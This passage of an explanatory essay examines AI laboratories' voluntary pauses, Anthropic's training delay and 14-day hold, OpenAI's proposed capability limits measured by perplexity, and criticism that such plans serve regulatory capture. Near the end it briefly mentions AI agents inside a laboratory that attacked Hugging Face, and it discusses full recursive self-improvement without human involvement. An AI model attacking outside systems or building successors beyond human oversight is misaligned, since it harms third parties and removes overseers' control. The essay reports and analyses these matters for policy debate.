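The pause has exceptions. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports, citing the essay's notes, that smaller research projects continue during the pre-training delay and will make up some of the lost time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced lines, Mythos and Fable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents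 the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Whether six weeks is a long time depends on the comparison. Amodei calls the delay substantial because, if Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, six weeks is nearly half its lead. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as Anthropic made in twelve weeks the year before. But once the six weeks are over, the company is still developing its models much faster than it did then.

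The 14-day hold is much weaker. For two weeks after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use that model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. They can carry on with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have provided. They lose the equivalent of 2.8 days' work if the new model would make research 20% faster, and 14 days' work if it would double the speed, so the restriction matters more as the danger of runaway self-improvement grows. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend it. With the 20% improvement, researchers would lose 18 days' work over a 90-day wait.

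He also distinguishes AI that helps people do research from *full recursive self-improvement*, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He calls the second dangerous for any company to attempt. This is hard to reconcile with the statement to investors in an S-1 that the business depends on closing the loop. Anthropic could close the loop and still avoid full recursive self-improvement by keeping people in charge of each step, but someone would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, and the company has a financial interest in requiring as little as possible.

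### OpenAI's answer

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The proposal calls for limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. A laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still oversee what the models were doing.

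OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position. It argued that without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down cannot know whether others are doing the same. According to Siddiqui, Altman had already used a September staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in 16 each time, its perplexity is 16, as though it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. But the number also depends on how a laboratory divides up the text. If it splits each word into two pieces and the model gives each correct piece a probability of one in four, the perplexity per piece is 4, even though the model predicts whole words no better.

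OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it. For now, the proposal has a scope and the outline of a restart condition, but no trigger that anyone could apply.

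### The case against the companies

Many critics think the leading laboratories want rules that protect their position. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* is when a company gets rules written to suit itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site hostile to the November plan, quotes a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He fears that laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and then use them to keep others out. He also objects that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but doesn't discuss controlling the officials who could shut it down.

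The timing adds to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that in June, Anthropic called on laboratories to slow or pause days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the man whose company is winning that competition should set its pace.

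Amodei's argument gives these critics some support. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give laboratories time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. If every company has to wait 90 days, the leader keeps its lead. But companies would be unlikely to agree to a plan that ruined them, and the economic models of racing suggest that firms coordinate their pace only when doing so is profitable.

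The companies have a decent reply on several points. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would face no new costs until it approached the frontier. The law would let states pass stricter rules, and complying with it wouldn't protect a company from being sued. Amodei also agrees with Karpf that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. But some of the work on AI rules has also been private. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

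Albergotti thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their warnings. That seems likely, but it doesn't answer the charge, because people can sincerely favour rules that also help them.

A more cynical explanation is that a laboratory that has fallen behind or run short of chips calls its slowdown a safety measure. This is possible for OpenAI, which lacked capacity in September, though it had also just had a serious incident. The explanation fits Anthropic's November delay less well. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had the best model on the market by then, and a company that only wanted an excuse wouldn't need to move more than 100 people off other work. That staffing figure comes from Anthropic, so an outside evaluator should confirm it.

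Other critics think the pauses achieve too little. In a second article, Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but reports that the laboratories haven't given them all the access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. He worries that audits will be ineffective if nobody has to act on them. He also points out that Amodei never explains how Anthropic would discover that it couldn't build AI safely. This is a serious weakness in the promise to stop. Amodei could fix it by naming in advance the test results that would change his mind, much as the insurer names a rate of wrongful refusals.

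### Governments that don't want to slow down

Both companies say they need common rules, but the American president opposes a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed it but doubted that research would slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address dangers that arise inside a laboratory, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

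Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies in September under which they police themselves, but it is voluntary. Government opposition also limits what the companies can agree among themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between competitors could be illegal without official support.

Congress may be more willing. Democrats won the House in November's elections, after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI companies and data centres. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said regulating AI would be a top priority. Amodei wants Congress to let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a laboratory must hold back a model, though Trump could veto such a law. The new Congress meets in January, the month Anthropic has to decide whether it has made enough progress to start training.
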